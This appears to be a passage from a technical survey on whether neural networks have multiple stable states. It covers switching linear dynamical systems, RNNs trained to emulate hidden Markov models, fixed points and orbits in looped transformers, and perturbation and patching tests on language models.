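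*Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2010) infers the number of regimes from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Its prior allows any number of regimes and favours persistent ones. The paper tests the method on data including honeybee dances and a Brazilian stock index. The inferred number still depends on what each regime's rule can express, since a rule that is too simple requires more regimes.

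### A linear rule for each regime

An ordinary hidden Markov model treats each observation as independent of the previous one once the label is known. A network's state depends directly on the state before it, so a better model lets the label choose a rule of motion. In a switching linear dynamical system,

z(t+1) = A_s z(t) + b_s + noise,

where z is the state or a summary of it, s is the current label, A_s is a matrix and b_s is a constant vector. *Bayesian Inference in Recurrent Explicit Duration Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes this model as the foundation of more advanced ones. Each regime normally has one fixed point, at (I − A_s)⁻¹b_s, and the eigenvalues of A_s show whether it is stable.

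It is tempting to read these points as the network's attractors, but two of the earlier one-unit examples show the danger. In the first, x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)), occasional pulses flip the state between +0.96 and −0.96. Near those two points the network follows

z(t+1) ≈ 0.17z(t) ± 0.80.

In the second, x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + 0.8u(t), the input u alternates between +1 and −1. A model fitted without the input gives

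z(t+1) = 0.2z(t) ± 0.8.

The two fits are almost the same, although the first system has two attractors under zero input and the second has only one attractor under any input. If the researcher also records u and adds an input term to the model, the second system needs only one regime, while the first still needs two. This requires recording every input that matters.

Curvature in a network's update map can also increase the number of regimes. The slope of tanh(x) falls from 1 at zero to 0.42 at ±1, so an accurate fit may need several linear pieces even though the map has one attractor. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) describes recurrent networks in which only P units have a ReLU and the rest are linear. The on-or-off pattern of those P units gives the exact regime at every step, so it doesn't have to be inferred. Ten such units allow 1,024 regimes, regardless of how many attractors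 the network has.

The basic switching model also assumes constant transition probabilities, but in a real network the chance of a switch depends on the input and on how close the state is to a boundary. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) lets the next label depend on the current position of z, so the fitted model also describes where switches happen. However, the way this model divides up the space depends on the order in which the labels are numbered, a weakness that *Tree-Structured Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems for Multi-Scale Modeling* (2018) points out.

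Newer versions relax other restrictions. The 2024 paper on explicit durations combines position-dependent switching with flexible dwell times. The survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to tell apart pairs of observations instead of reconstructing the recording. The aim is to recover the true switching dynamics rather than one of many descriptions that fit equally well.

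### Enough visits and a sound projection

A regime that appears only a few times gives unreliable estimates. With p = 0.8, visits last 5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The standard error of that average is therefore about 1.4 steps after ten visits and 0.14 after a thousand. A model with ten labels also has 90 free transition probabilities, and many transitions may never occur in a short recording.

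The linear rules need even more data. For a network of 100 units, each matrix A_s has 10,000 entries. Researchers therefore usually project the states onto a few directions first, often those in which the activity varies most. This projection can discard activity that matters. The sentiment networks described earlier stored the effect of "not" outside their two main directions, so a model fitted to only those two would have no regime for it.

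A projection can also create clusters. Suppose a state moves around a circle of radius 1 at constant angular speed ω. Its horizontal coordinate, cos(ωt), is beyond ±0.8 for 41% of the time and between −0.2 and 0.2 for only 13%, although the two ranges have the same total width. A two-label model of this coordinate would split the recording into "left" and "right" regimes with quick passages between them. A second coordinate would reveal the steady rotation.

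### Tying each regime to a fixed point

A researcher who can train the network can anchor the regimes in its actual dynamics. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, wanted to fix two problems with linearising at fixed points: it is unclear which point to use at each moment, and errors build up as the linear model runs.

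Their method trains a recurrent network together with a switching model and a small auxiliary network, E. At each step, E takes the switching model's state a(t−1) and returns an expansion point e, which should lie near a true fixed point. The model then moves according to

a(t) − e = J(e)(a(t−1) − e) + B(e)(u(t) − u*),

where J and B are the recurrent network's derivatives with respect to its state and its input, and u* is a reference input, often zero. The expansion point plays the role of the label, but it can vary continuously, so nobody has to choose the number of regimes.

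Training minimises four quantities together: the task error of the recurrent network, the task error of the switching model, how far the network would move in one step from e, and the gap between the two systems' trajectories. The trained switching model can run through a whole trial by itself. On both synthetic tasks, this model followed its network more closely than the standard method followed an ordinary network, even though the standard method restarted from the true state at every step.

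The first task was a version of the three memory switches, using a GRU with 100 units. An ordinary GRU solved it with stable points at the corners of a cube and saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU instead had eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. A disturbance along those directions would keep at least 53% of its size over the 25 steps of a trial, so the memories do not clearly pass the return test.

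This weak stability was enough for the task because each channel received a new +1 or −1 on two steps out of three, so no memory had to last long. But joint training changed the network it was meant to explain. When Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU, the marginal points also replaced its stable corners and saddles. The result therefore describes the jointly trained network and can't replace an analysis of the original.

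In the second task, a network of 128 units had to add up one of two noisy inputs, and a constant context signal determined which one. The model recovered two line attractors, one for each context, and an ordinary network had nearly the same arrangement. The model separates the two lines correctly, but they fail the coexistence test because each exists only under its own context signal.

The last test used recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements, with 2,296 trials in 108 conditions. Smith and colleagues placed their system inside LFADS, a model that infers the dynamics behind such recordings. The expansion points varied slightly, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial. A single linear system therefore described all the movements, although counting expansion points would have suggested many regimes.

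### Networks trained to imitate a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model has discrete labels by construction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) found that recurrent networks trained to produce the same kind of output use a mechanism other than noise-driven switching between attractors, one for each label.

The networks were plain recurrent networks with 50, 150 or 200 ReLU units. Their only input was fresh Gaussian noise at every step, in 1, 10, 100 or 200 dimensions, and their output was one of three symbols. Four of the target models had two to five labels in a chain, where each label leads only to its neighbours. Three training runs for each combination of size, input dimension and chain model gave 144 networks. Six more networks learned a model with three fully connected labels or one with four labels in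 a ring. The detailed analysis covers networks with 150 units and 100-dimensional noise.

In the two-label target, each label persists with probability 0.95 at each step, so the average visit lasts 20 steps. One label almost always produces the first symbol, and the other almost always produces the third. Training compared batches of output sequences with sequences from the target, since two random processes can't match step by step. The trained networks closely reproduced how often each symbol appeared, how often the output changed and which symbol followed which. These three measures depend on the average visit length but not on the shape of its distribution, so they don't show whether visit lengths were geometrically distributed.

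When Torre and colleagues switched off the noise and started the networks from random states, every run ended at the same fixed point, for all types of target. With the noise on, the state instead moved around a closed orbit in one direction, slowing in separate zones that corresponded to different outputs. The orbit's size grew in proportion to the noise variance.

Zero-mean noise can sustain this motion because the units are nonlinear. A ReLU near its threshold passes upward fluctuations and blocks downward ones, so the noise gives a net push. Torre and colleagues calculated that the first-order effect of the noise averages out, while a second-order effect grows with the noise variance. This second-order push appeared during training, around the same time as the orbit.

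To find where the switches begin, they started many short runs at each location and measured the residency time, which is the average number of steps before the most likely output changed. They also counted how often the output's trend reversed before that change and how many unstable directions the Jacobian had.

| Zone | Residency time | Reversals of the output's trend | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|
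| Cluster | More than 8 steps | 5–20 | Almost entirely contracting |
| Kick-zone | 2–8 steps | About 2–4 | A few unstable directions |
| Transition | Fewer than 2 steps | Fewer than 1 | Directed, nearly deterministic flow |

Runs that started from the same point in a cluster spread out when they received different noise, and only some of them crossed into the next cluster. Runs that started in a transition stayed close together even when the noise differed. Noise therefore determines when a switch begins but has little effect on the path it takes.

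Six of the 150 units in the two-label network start the switches. These "kick neurons" form two groups of three, one for each direction. The units within a group excite one another and inhibit the other group. When the state is in the cluster that a group helps it leave, that group's units receive strongly negative inputs and are silent. In the kick-zone, their inputs are close to the threshold, so a small fluctuation can turn them on. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise and drive the kick neurons.

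Torre and colleagues tested this account by changing the activity of selected units for 60 steps while keeping the starting state and the noise the same. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise to the population that drives them, kept the state in its current cluster. Doubling the kick neurons' activity or that noise sent the state past the opposite cluster. The same changes to other units did not disrupt the switching. The two-label target would keep one label for 60 steps in only about 5% of cases, so the silenced runs were long enough to tell whether silencing prevented switching.

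The number of slow zones did not always match the number of labels. Networks trained on longer chains still used one orbit with no additional slow zones, and produced the intermediate output probabilities by changing the angle at which the output layer reads the orbit. In the five-label chain, a visit to a middle label lasts only about 1.06 steps on average, so the network has little need for a slow zone to keep its state there. Networks trained on the fully connected and ring models combined several orbits, each linking a pair of slow zones.

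The targets were simple and symmetric, and the analysis kept only training runs that converged, so it is unclear how common the mechanism is. But one clear case is enough to show that discrete regimes don't imply multistability. The clusters persist and the flow inside them is locally contracting, yet neither remains an attractor without noise. The replay test described earlier would show whether the two clusters coexist while the noise is on.

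### The same labels from other mechanisms

Other networks do switch between attractors. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026) train networks to follow a chosen random process in a few dimensions. In one design, the process has several energy minima, and an input tilts the landscape to select one. In another, the state cycles between attractors in a set order without any change in input. A hidden Markov model could produce similar sequences of labels from recordings of both designs and of the networks of Torre and colleagues. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, by contrast, the evidence for coexisting conditions comes from an experiment in which the rhythms outlast the pulses that select them.

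A network can follow discrete labels even if it has no slow zones of its own. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* shows that networks with purely linear recurrence and a nonlinear output layer predict the output of hidden Markov models almost as well as the best possible method. If two runs of a linear network receive the same input, the difference between them follows d(t+1) = A d(t), where A is the matrix of recurrent weights. When all the eigenvalues of A have a magnitude below 1, this difference shrinks to zero whatever the input, so the network has only one stable response to each input. Its state represents the probability of each label, and the distinct regimes are in the process that generates the data.

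Gozukara and colleagues describe the brain's regimes as attractors that activity hovers near without fully settling. They may be right, but a hidden Markov model fitted to a recording can't establish this, because an orbit or a changing input could produce the same labels.

A recording can also hide attractors. *Macroscopic dynamics of quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons subject to correlated noise* (2026) studies a model network in which noise shared by all the neurons drives the population back and forth between a quiet and an active attractor. The noise can blur the average activity so much that its distribution has a single peak, so counting peaks would lead a researcher to find only one of the two stable states.

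## Transformers that repeat the same layers

Looped transformers suit the tests for alternative stable states better than ordinary language models do. They repeat one block of layers, so the same update map is applied to the state in every loop while the text stays fixed. That text is an input the model receives in normal use, unlike the zero input used for the sentiment networks. A researcher can measure how far the state moves in each loop, run more loops, or restart from a different state.

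### Inside the loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two input layers, the prelude P, turn the text x into a set of vectors, e. A core of four layers, R, repeatedly updates another set of vectors, s, with one vector for each token. After r loops, two output layers, the coda C, turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

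e = P(x)
s(0) = random numbers
s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)) for i = 1, ..., r
probabilities = C(s(r)).

With 32 loops, the average during training, the text passes through 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2), although the model contains only eight. The number of loops varied randomly in training so that the model would also work with more or fewer.

The core receives e again at every loop, which researchers call input injection. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves a guess step by step and needs the data at every step. Without input injection, the text would affect the result only through the starting state. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, for almost all weights, a looped network without input injection has isolated fixed points, and only finitely many if its states stay in a bounded region. All texts of the same length would then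 share the same possible endpoints, and the text would determine only which basin the state starts in. With input injection, each text defines its own map, and researchers can vary the starting state without changing the text.

Huginn starts from random numbers to encourage the core to reach the same result from any start, a property called path independence. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) shows that a looped language model can work without a random start. In a comparison of models with 730 million parameters, starting from e gave better scores on six of ten benchmarks, but path independence was not measured.

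### Points, orbits and drifts

Geiping and colleagues followed individual tokens through the loops and plotted their states along the directions in which they varied most. Many tokens moved to a fixed point. Others, such as the "3" in a maths question about a three-egg omelette, fell into an orbit. A few, including "wrong" in a request for help with making a bomb, drifted steadily in one direction. The researchers call these drifts "sliders" and suggest that the model could use them to count loops.

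A slider in Huginn cannot drift in a straight line forever, because the core ends each loop by rescaling every vector, which keeps the state in a bounded region. The drift is therefore either a long transient or part of a slow orbit.

When a model's state follows an orbit, its answer can depend on the loop at which it stops. Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) therefore average the predictions over the states that the model visits in the long run, instead of taking the prediction from a single state (*Invariant-Measure Reasoners*).

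The plots of Geiping and colleagues cover selected tokens, so they don't show how common each kind of movement is. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, counted them over all the tokens in the test questions of GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. They ran 128 loops and compared each token's state after every loop with its final state, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They then sorted the tokens as follows:

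1. If at least 90% of the similarities are 0.95 or higher, the token has reached a fixed point.
2. Otherwise, the researchers subtract the best-fitting straight line and look for the strongest regular oscillation in what remains. If it swings by at least 0.05 and completes at least two cycles, the token is in an orbit.
3. If there is no such oscillation but the fitted line rises by more than 0.05 over the run, the token is a slider.
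4. Any other token is "unknown".

Almost every token reached a fixed point. The exceptions in Huginn depended on the text placed before the question:

| Text before the question | Tokens that did not reach a fixed point | Questions with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| Long description of the assistant's character | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
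| One sentence about helping with maths | 0.01% | 0.45% |

Geiping and colleagues had plotted their orbits using the long description, where orbits are most frequent. In a version of the Llama language model that other researchers had converted to use loops, at most 0.08% of questions contained an exception.

Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting trajectories. They caution that the percentages change considerably with other thresholds, although orbits and sliders remained rare. The test for a fixed point is also loose. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so a token could keep circling within that angle of its final state and still count as settled.

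The state can keep changing from layer to layer even after it has stopped changing from loop to loop. Suppose the core has layers B₁ to B₄ and a full loop leaves the state x* unchanged, so that B₄(B₃(B₂(B₁(x*)))) = x*. Applying B₁ to both sides shows that B₁(x*) is unchanged by a loop that begins at the second layer. The same argument applies to the other layers, so each has its own fixed point. The state therefore follows the same closed path in every loop. Blayney and colleagues confirmed this in Huginn, the converted Llama and a third model, Parcae, on 256 GSM8k questions. This cycle looks like a single point if the state is recorded only once per loop.

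### The same end from different starts

When Geiping and colleagues restarted the loop from several random states, each token behaved the same way every time. A token whose state settled reached the same fixed point from each start, and the orbits and drifts also recurred.

This result is evidence against alternative stable states. If every starting state leads to the same final state for a given text, the network has only one attractor for that text, and different texts lead to different final states only because they define different maps.

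However, the test was small, with up to five runs for a few tokens from three example prompts. Even if two basins each captured half of the random starts, five runs would all end in the same basin one time in sixteen. If a second basin captured a tenth of the starts, all five runs would miss it 59% of the time.

Random starts also cover only part of the state space. In Huginn, each token's starting vector consists of 5,280 random numbers with the same variance, so its length is nearly the same every time. A basin that contains few vectors of that length would rarely appear in the test. A researcher could search more widely by starting the loop from the end states of other texts. Geiping and colleagues tried something similar to save computation, starting each new token from the previous token's final state. The state then settled one or two loops sooner on average, but this doesn't show that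 it reached the same end state as it would have from a random start.

Mathematical guarantees of convergence leave the same gap. *Solve the Loop* (2026) assumes that, within some ball of states, the map keeps every state inside the ball and shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor. The ball can then contain only one fixed point, because the map would have to bring two fixed points closer together while leaving both in place. But there may be other attractors outside the ball. For example, the map tanh(2x) meets the assumption on two separate intervals, from −1 to −0.45 and from 0.45 to 1, and has an attractor in each.

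### How many loops a token needs

Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured how quickly tokens settle in a small model trained with an average of eight loops. Logan compared the model's next-token probabilities after each loop with those from the previous loop, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. The average divergence was 0.39 at loop 2, 0.00054 at loop 8 and 0.0000085 at loop 16. The change in the state itself also shrank, so the state was not still moving freely in directions that don't affect the output.

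Tokens settled at different times. If a divergence above 0.001 counts as movement, the median token had settled by about loop 6, but 33% of tokens were still moving at loop 7, 10% at loop 8 and 0.1% at loop 16. Spaces and line breaks settled first and content words last. The slow tokens also slowed the fall in average divergence. Based on the figures above, the average fell by about two thirds per loop between loops 2 and 8, but by only about 40% per loop between loops 8 and 16, when slow tokens accounted for most of the remaining divergence.

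Logan then stopped updating each token once its divergence fell below a threshold. The model predicted text as well as it did with eight loops per token, but used 4.94 loops on average. Stopping with a linear classifier, trained to predict from the state when a token would settle, took an average of 7.99 loops. These results come from one model and one training run.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, define a token's convergence depth more strictly. For a token with state h(r) after loop r, the relative change is

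ρ(r) = ‖h(r) − h(r−1)‖ / ‖h(r−1)‖,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The convergence depth is the first loop from which ρ stays below 2% until the end of the observation, in this case loop 32. A brief pause in the movement therefore doesn't count as settling. At least four consecutive changes must be below the threshold, so a token that slows down only in the last loops doesn't count either.

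Huang and colleagues found that later tokens often settled before earlier ones, even though each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. They tested a model with 100 million parameters, trained with an average of five loops, on 13,707 token positions from eight text samples. The rank correlation between position and convergence depth was only 0.14 overall, where 1 would mean that depth always increased with position, and it ranged from −0.10 to 0.47 between samples. All but two positions converged within 32 loops.

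### What counts as the state, and as standing still

A token's next vector depends on both its current vector and the earlier tokens, because attention uses keys and values, which are vectors the model computes from those earlier tokens. Huang and colleagues therefore define the state as the vectors of all tokens together with their keys and values. During generation, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, so two runs can have the same vector for the newest token and still diverge because their stored keys or values differ.

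This also makes each token an input-driven system, even when the text is fixed, because the values it reads from earlier tokens change from loop to loop until those tokens settle. Huang and colleagues prove that a token converges to one fixed point if the values it reads converge and its own update shrinks distances by a fixed factor for each set of those values. This holds from any start in the region where the update shrinks distances. The proof assumes this shrinking, and they note that their measurements do not establish it for the whole state space.

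They also tested whether the stored values had settled in a way that matters for the output. The model normally keeps the keys and values from every loop, but in this test it kept only those from the last loop, and later tokens read them in every loop. This should make little difference if the state stops changing early. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters that always used five loops in training, accuracy on GSM8k fell from 50.6% to 21.2%. In a model of the same size whose number of loops varied in training, it fell only from 50.3% to 47.9%.

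The 2% tolerance can hide slow movement. A token that circled once every 20 loops, at a radius of 6% of its vector's length, would change by just under 2% per loop. In the 100-million-parameter model, the median change at loop 64 was still 0.33% per loop. If changes of this size all pointed in the same direction, they would move the state by a third of its length in 100 loops. But they may be only rounding error, because the model stores its states in a 16-bit format that can round each number by up to about 0.4%. A researcher could distinguish drift from rounding error by comparing states many loops apart, since drift adds up while rounding errors tend to cancel.

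The state may not converge even if its steps keep shrinking. For example, if it moves by 1/t at loop t, always in the same direction, it moves by only 0.01 at loop 100. But it still travels about 0.69 between loops 100 and 200, about as far as it did between loops 50 and 100. Blayney and colleagues saw similar behavior in Ouro, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters. The change per loop became small, but the state kept drifting over 128 loops without reaching a fixed point.

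Cosine similarity can also make a diverging state look stable. In some untrained networks without input injection, the state vector grew longer at every loop, so each new contribution turned it less and less. The similarity between successive states approached 1 even though the state was moving away without limit. Measuring the vector's length as well as its direction reveals this divergence.

### Several ends for one problem

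The clearest evidence for alternative stable states in looped networks comes from models that solve puzzles. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network that repeats one module to fill in a Sudoku grid. They report several fixed points for a single puzzle, some at wrong solutions. On many puzzles, the error stayed level for many repetitions and then dropped to zero almost at once. On others, the state settled at a wrong solution.

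If the state is still at a wrong solution when the run ends, it may be at an attractor or at a saddle that it would leave later. Only a longer run or a set of small pushes could distinguish the two. Ren and Liu raised the accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9% by training on easier versions of the puzzles, altering the input and combining differently trained models. All of these change the update map, so the improvement doesn't show that a right and a wrong attractor coexist under one map.

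Correct solutions were not always stable. When Ren and Liu gave the model puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it sometimes found the answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. It kept a correct answer on only about 75% of these puzzles. Training on partly solved grids removed the problem, so the network had to learn to stay at the solution.

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, tested directly whether stable states coexist by keeping the weights and the problem fixed and varying only the starting state. They trained a small looped transformer to solve systems of eight equations with eight unknowns. Each unknown is 0, 1 or 2, and the arithmetic wraps around after 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the network had several stable fixed points for one problem. Each had its own basin, and most were at wrong answers.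 Small disturbances shrank in every direction. This is multistability in the strict sense, although it made the network worse at its task.

After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points lost their stability and became saddles. This left the network without alternative stable states, and trajectories began to reach the correct answer.

The old endpoints, now saddles, still affect the trained network because a trajectory that passes near one can linger there for a long time. Lai and colleagues found the same pattern in four kinds of trained model, on Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and visual puzzles. The starting state affected how long a run took to converge, and on hard problems a tiny change in it could lengthen the run by orders of magnitude. When they mapped the starting states by convergence time, the boundaries between regions were fractal. These boundaries separate fast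 and slow routes to the same final state, whereas the similarly tangled boundaries in the networks that Kong and Lai studied separated routes to different final states.

The saddles correspond to nearly correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a dead end in a maze. A run that stopped near one would appear to have settled on a wrong answer. The state would pass a short test of persistence and might recover from a push in most directions, since a saddle repels only in some directions.

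*Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) starts its models from many random states to cover more than one basin. This helps if some starts lead to a correct attractor and others to a wrong one. If there is only one attractor, several starts can still help by giving the model more chances to avoid a slow route to it.

### More loops than in training

A model at a stable fixed point can run for any number of further loops without its predictions getting worse. Logan's model, trained with an average of eight loops and a maximum of 32, had a prediction error of 3.202 after eight loops and 3.203 after both 16 and 32. A smaller model that always used four loops in training had an error of 1.97 at four loops but 2.50 at 16, while a model of the same size trained with a varying number of loops stayed at 1.88. The four-loop model had learned to give a good answer at loop 4, but its training did not require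 the state to stay there.

Training through only the last few loops can also produce fixed points, even when the number of loops never varies. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five loops and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When training adjusted the weights through all five loops, perplexity rose from 20.6 at loop 5 to 26.1 at loop 64. When it adjusted them through only the last two, perplexity rose only from 22.3 to 22.7. Their explanation is that the last two loops then have to turn whatever state they receive into a good prediction, which favours states that further loops leave unchanged. Input injection was essential. Without it, the perplexity of the model trained through all five loops rose from 39.9 to 9,349.

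Blayney and colleagues isolated the effect of stability by building small models in which a single number, ρ, sets how much of the old state each loop carries forward directly. They trained these models with at most 16 loops and ran them for up to 128. At ρ = 0.25, the state stayed about the same size and the predictions remained good. At ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse after 16 loops. Ouro, which has no input injection and was trained with four loops, also performs worse when run for more.

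A result about stability from one trained model may not hold for another with the same design, because chance in training can change how a model behaves. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports five training runs of one looped model that differed only in their random seed. In three runs, extra loops first helped the model solve harder problems and then made its performance worse, an effect the paper calls "latent overthinking". Another run showed neither the benefit nor the decline.

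Some looped models never run long enough for their long-term behaviour to matter. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one with 20 billion parameters that uses only two loops and applies each layer twice before moving on to the next. A researcher could repeat its layers a hundred times and look for attractors, but any attractors found would describe the model running far longer than it does in practice.

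## Push-and-return tests in ordinary transformers

Most language models pass each token through their layers only once. A researcher can still push the state of such a model and see whether the push fades, but must first decide what counts as the state.

### What a push can change

Because each layer has its own weights, a test across layers can only show whether a displaced vector rejoins the path of an undisturbed run by the final layer. This resembles the stability of a moving response in an input-driven network, but there are few layers in which to observe it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32.

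The map stays the same from one token to the next, but the state includes the cache, which holds the keys and values that every layer has stored for earlier tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token, sixteen times as many as a residual-stream vector, so after 1,000 tokens the state contains more than 65 million numbers. The residual-stream vector does not carry over, because the next token starts at the first layer from its own embedding.

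In an undisturbed run, the text determines the whole cache, so the text fully describes the state. Pushing a token's vector at layer 10, for example, changes the keys and values that higher layers store for that token, and these stay in the cache even if the text remains the same. A push can therefore have a lasting effect either through the altered cache or by leading the model to choose a different token, which then becomes part of the text.

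Jaca and colleagues measured the distance between two runs. It fluctuated strongly when they compared only the newest token's vectors, but was much smoother when they compared windows of successive tokens. They liken a language model to a delay system, whose next step depends on a stretch of its past states.

### Pushes across the layers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) displaced vectors inside Llama 3.1 8B and tracked how they moved afterward. They first recorded the last token's vector at 64 points, two per layer, for 1,000 passages of text, and found the two directions in which these vectors varied most. Then, for a single prompt, they replaced the vector at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with points from a grid in the plane of those two directions. Their plots show how each displaced vector moved over the next 12 recording points, or six layers.

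Vectors displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back towards the undisturbed path. Those displaced at layer 0 often ended up far from it, and those displaced at layer 31 recovered even less. Fernando and Guitchounts compare the layers but give no percentage for the return. They describe the model as self-correcting and the path as similar to an attractor.

The failure at layer 31 is uninformative, because almost no layers remain in which a vector could recover. The pushes were also more drastic than they appear in the plots. A grid point fixes only two coordinates, and the researchers filled in the other 4,094 directions with average values, so each replacement erased most of what was specific to the prompt. A return within the plane does not show whether that information came back. The experiment also had only one path to return to, so it did not test for coexisting stable states. Fernando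 and Guitchounts note that such jumps may not resemble the subtler changes that normally occur in a model, and suggest adding noise or swapping in vectors from other inputs.

A vector can also appear to return because the residual stream grows. Suppose a sideways push of length 5 turns a vector of length 10 by 27 degrees. If later layers add a length of 90 in the original direction, regardless of the push, the angle falls to 3 degrees. The push then has less effect on the next layer, because that layer rescales its input. But the angle alone is misleading, because the push still has length 5.

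### Plateaus and boundaries

Smaller pushes often have little effect. *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, a 2024 report on GPT-2, describes pushing activation vectors in random directions and measuring how much the output changed. The output hardly changed at first when the starting vector came from real text, but it changed immediately when the starting vector was itself random. The insensitivity is therefore specific to the region that real text occupies.

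*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes how a model's output changed as researchers moved its internal state, just after the first layer, in a straight line from one prompt's vector to another's. The output stayed nearly constant, changed sharply, and then stayed nearly constant again. The path typically crossed only one such boundary between stable regions, although hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign along the way. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries sharpened with training and model size.

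A function that acts only once can produce two flat regions with a sharp boundary, so this pattern is not enough to show two basins of attraction. For example, y = tanh(20x) is nearly flat at −1 for most negative x and at +1 for most positive x, with a steep rise between them. It has no repeated steps, so nothing returns to a stable state after a push. The resemblance to basins is closest in the set-up described in *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 post, where the two texts differ only in their last token, so the rest of the context and all the later layers are the same on both sides of the boundary.

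Measuring the displacement after each layer can tell the two apart by showing whether it shrinks gradually. There is some evidence that it does. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that plateaus become more pronounced when more layers separate the push from the measurement.

Their own experiments, on six open models, tested whether the plateau extends equally far in all directions. They rotated a token's vector at layer 2 without changing its length, and measured how far this moved the vector at the second-to-last layer. Some rotations were towards a direction that represents a concept, such as the average difference between matched sentences about "he" and "she". Others were towards a mixture of two concepts or a random direction.

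They summarise the shape of the plateau with an exponent p. If a model is equally sensitive to two concepts, a push that mixes them evenly has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push along either one alone to leave the plateau, with size measured by the sine of the rotation angle. For random directions p was about 2, so mixing made no difference. For concept directions the median was 2.3, so a mixture has to be about 5% larger. This small effect appeared in all six models.

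Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the plateaus as error correction that preserves concepts and suppresses interference between them. The alternatives they name are broad basins of attraction and a mechanism that removes any part of a vector that real text would not produce. All three would make a model insensitive to small pushes, so the plateaus do not favour one explanation over the others.

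### Growth, funnelling and leakage

Jaca and colleagues followed much smaller pushes, close to the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic, through the layers of two small models. The displacement grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last few. In the middle layers it was proportional to the size of the original push. The early growth is compatible with a plateau, which only requires the change to stay small compared with the usual distance between vectors, because the undisturbed vectors can grow too.

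*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in three models and multiplied these matrices to find the layers' combined effect on a small push. It then calculated the effective rank of the product, which is low when a few directions account for most of the total squared amplification. The effective rank was 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the paper concludes that a push persists through the layers in only about seven of 4,096 directions. For OLMo 3 7B, it was about 42 after training and 326 before.

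A low effective rank does not show that pushes in the other directions die out. A stack of layers that amplified one direction a hundredfold and left the other 4,095 unchanged would have an effective rank of about 20, even though no push would shrink. Each layer in the calculation also had only one token to attend to, so the result leaves out the influence of the surrounding text, which could restore a displaced vector or disturb it further.

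A push can also spread from one token to others before it fades. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a concept's vector to the tokens of one sentence out of ten and asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct which sentence they had altered. The model chose correctly in up to 88% of trials when they added the vector at layer 2, but its accuracy fell to chance (10%) when they added it beyond layer 8. They explain that later layers weaken the vector, but attention can pass the signal to other tokens first if enough layers remain to process it. The pushed token's own vector may therefore return to normal while other tokens still carry the effect.

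Their work also shows why such tests need matched controls. When they asked the model whether it had detected an injection, its adjusted accuracy reached 97% for strong injections at layer 0. But the same injections increased "yes" answers just as much on factual questions whose correct answer was no, so the apparent detection was a general shift towards "yes".

### Patching true answers into false ones

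Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the matching vector from another. Used as a stability test, it gives the network's state a large push toward a particular alternative state. The run has recovered if it continues as before, but if it produces the other run's outcome instead, the push may have moved the state across a boundary.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used patching to argue that false answers are attractors. Akarlar tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model, on 61 prompts. Fourteen asked for plain facts, 14 contained a false premise, and 22 referred to invented things, such as a "Krasnov Effect" in physics. The other 11 involved common misconceptions, arithmetic or several steps of reasoning. Akarlar generated 20 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.7 and searched them for phrases that marked an answer as true or false.

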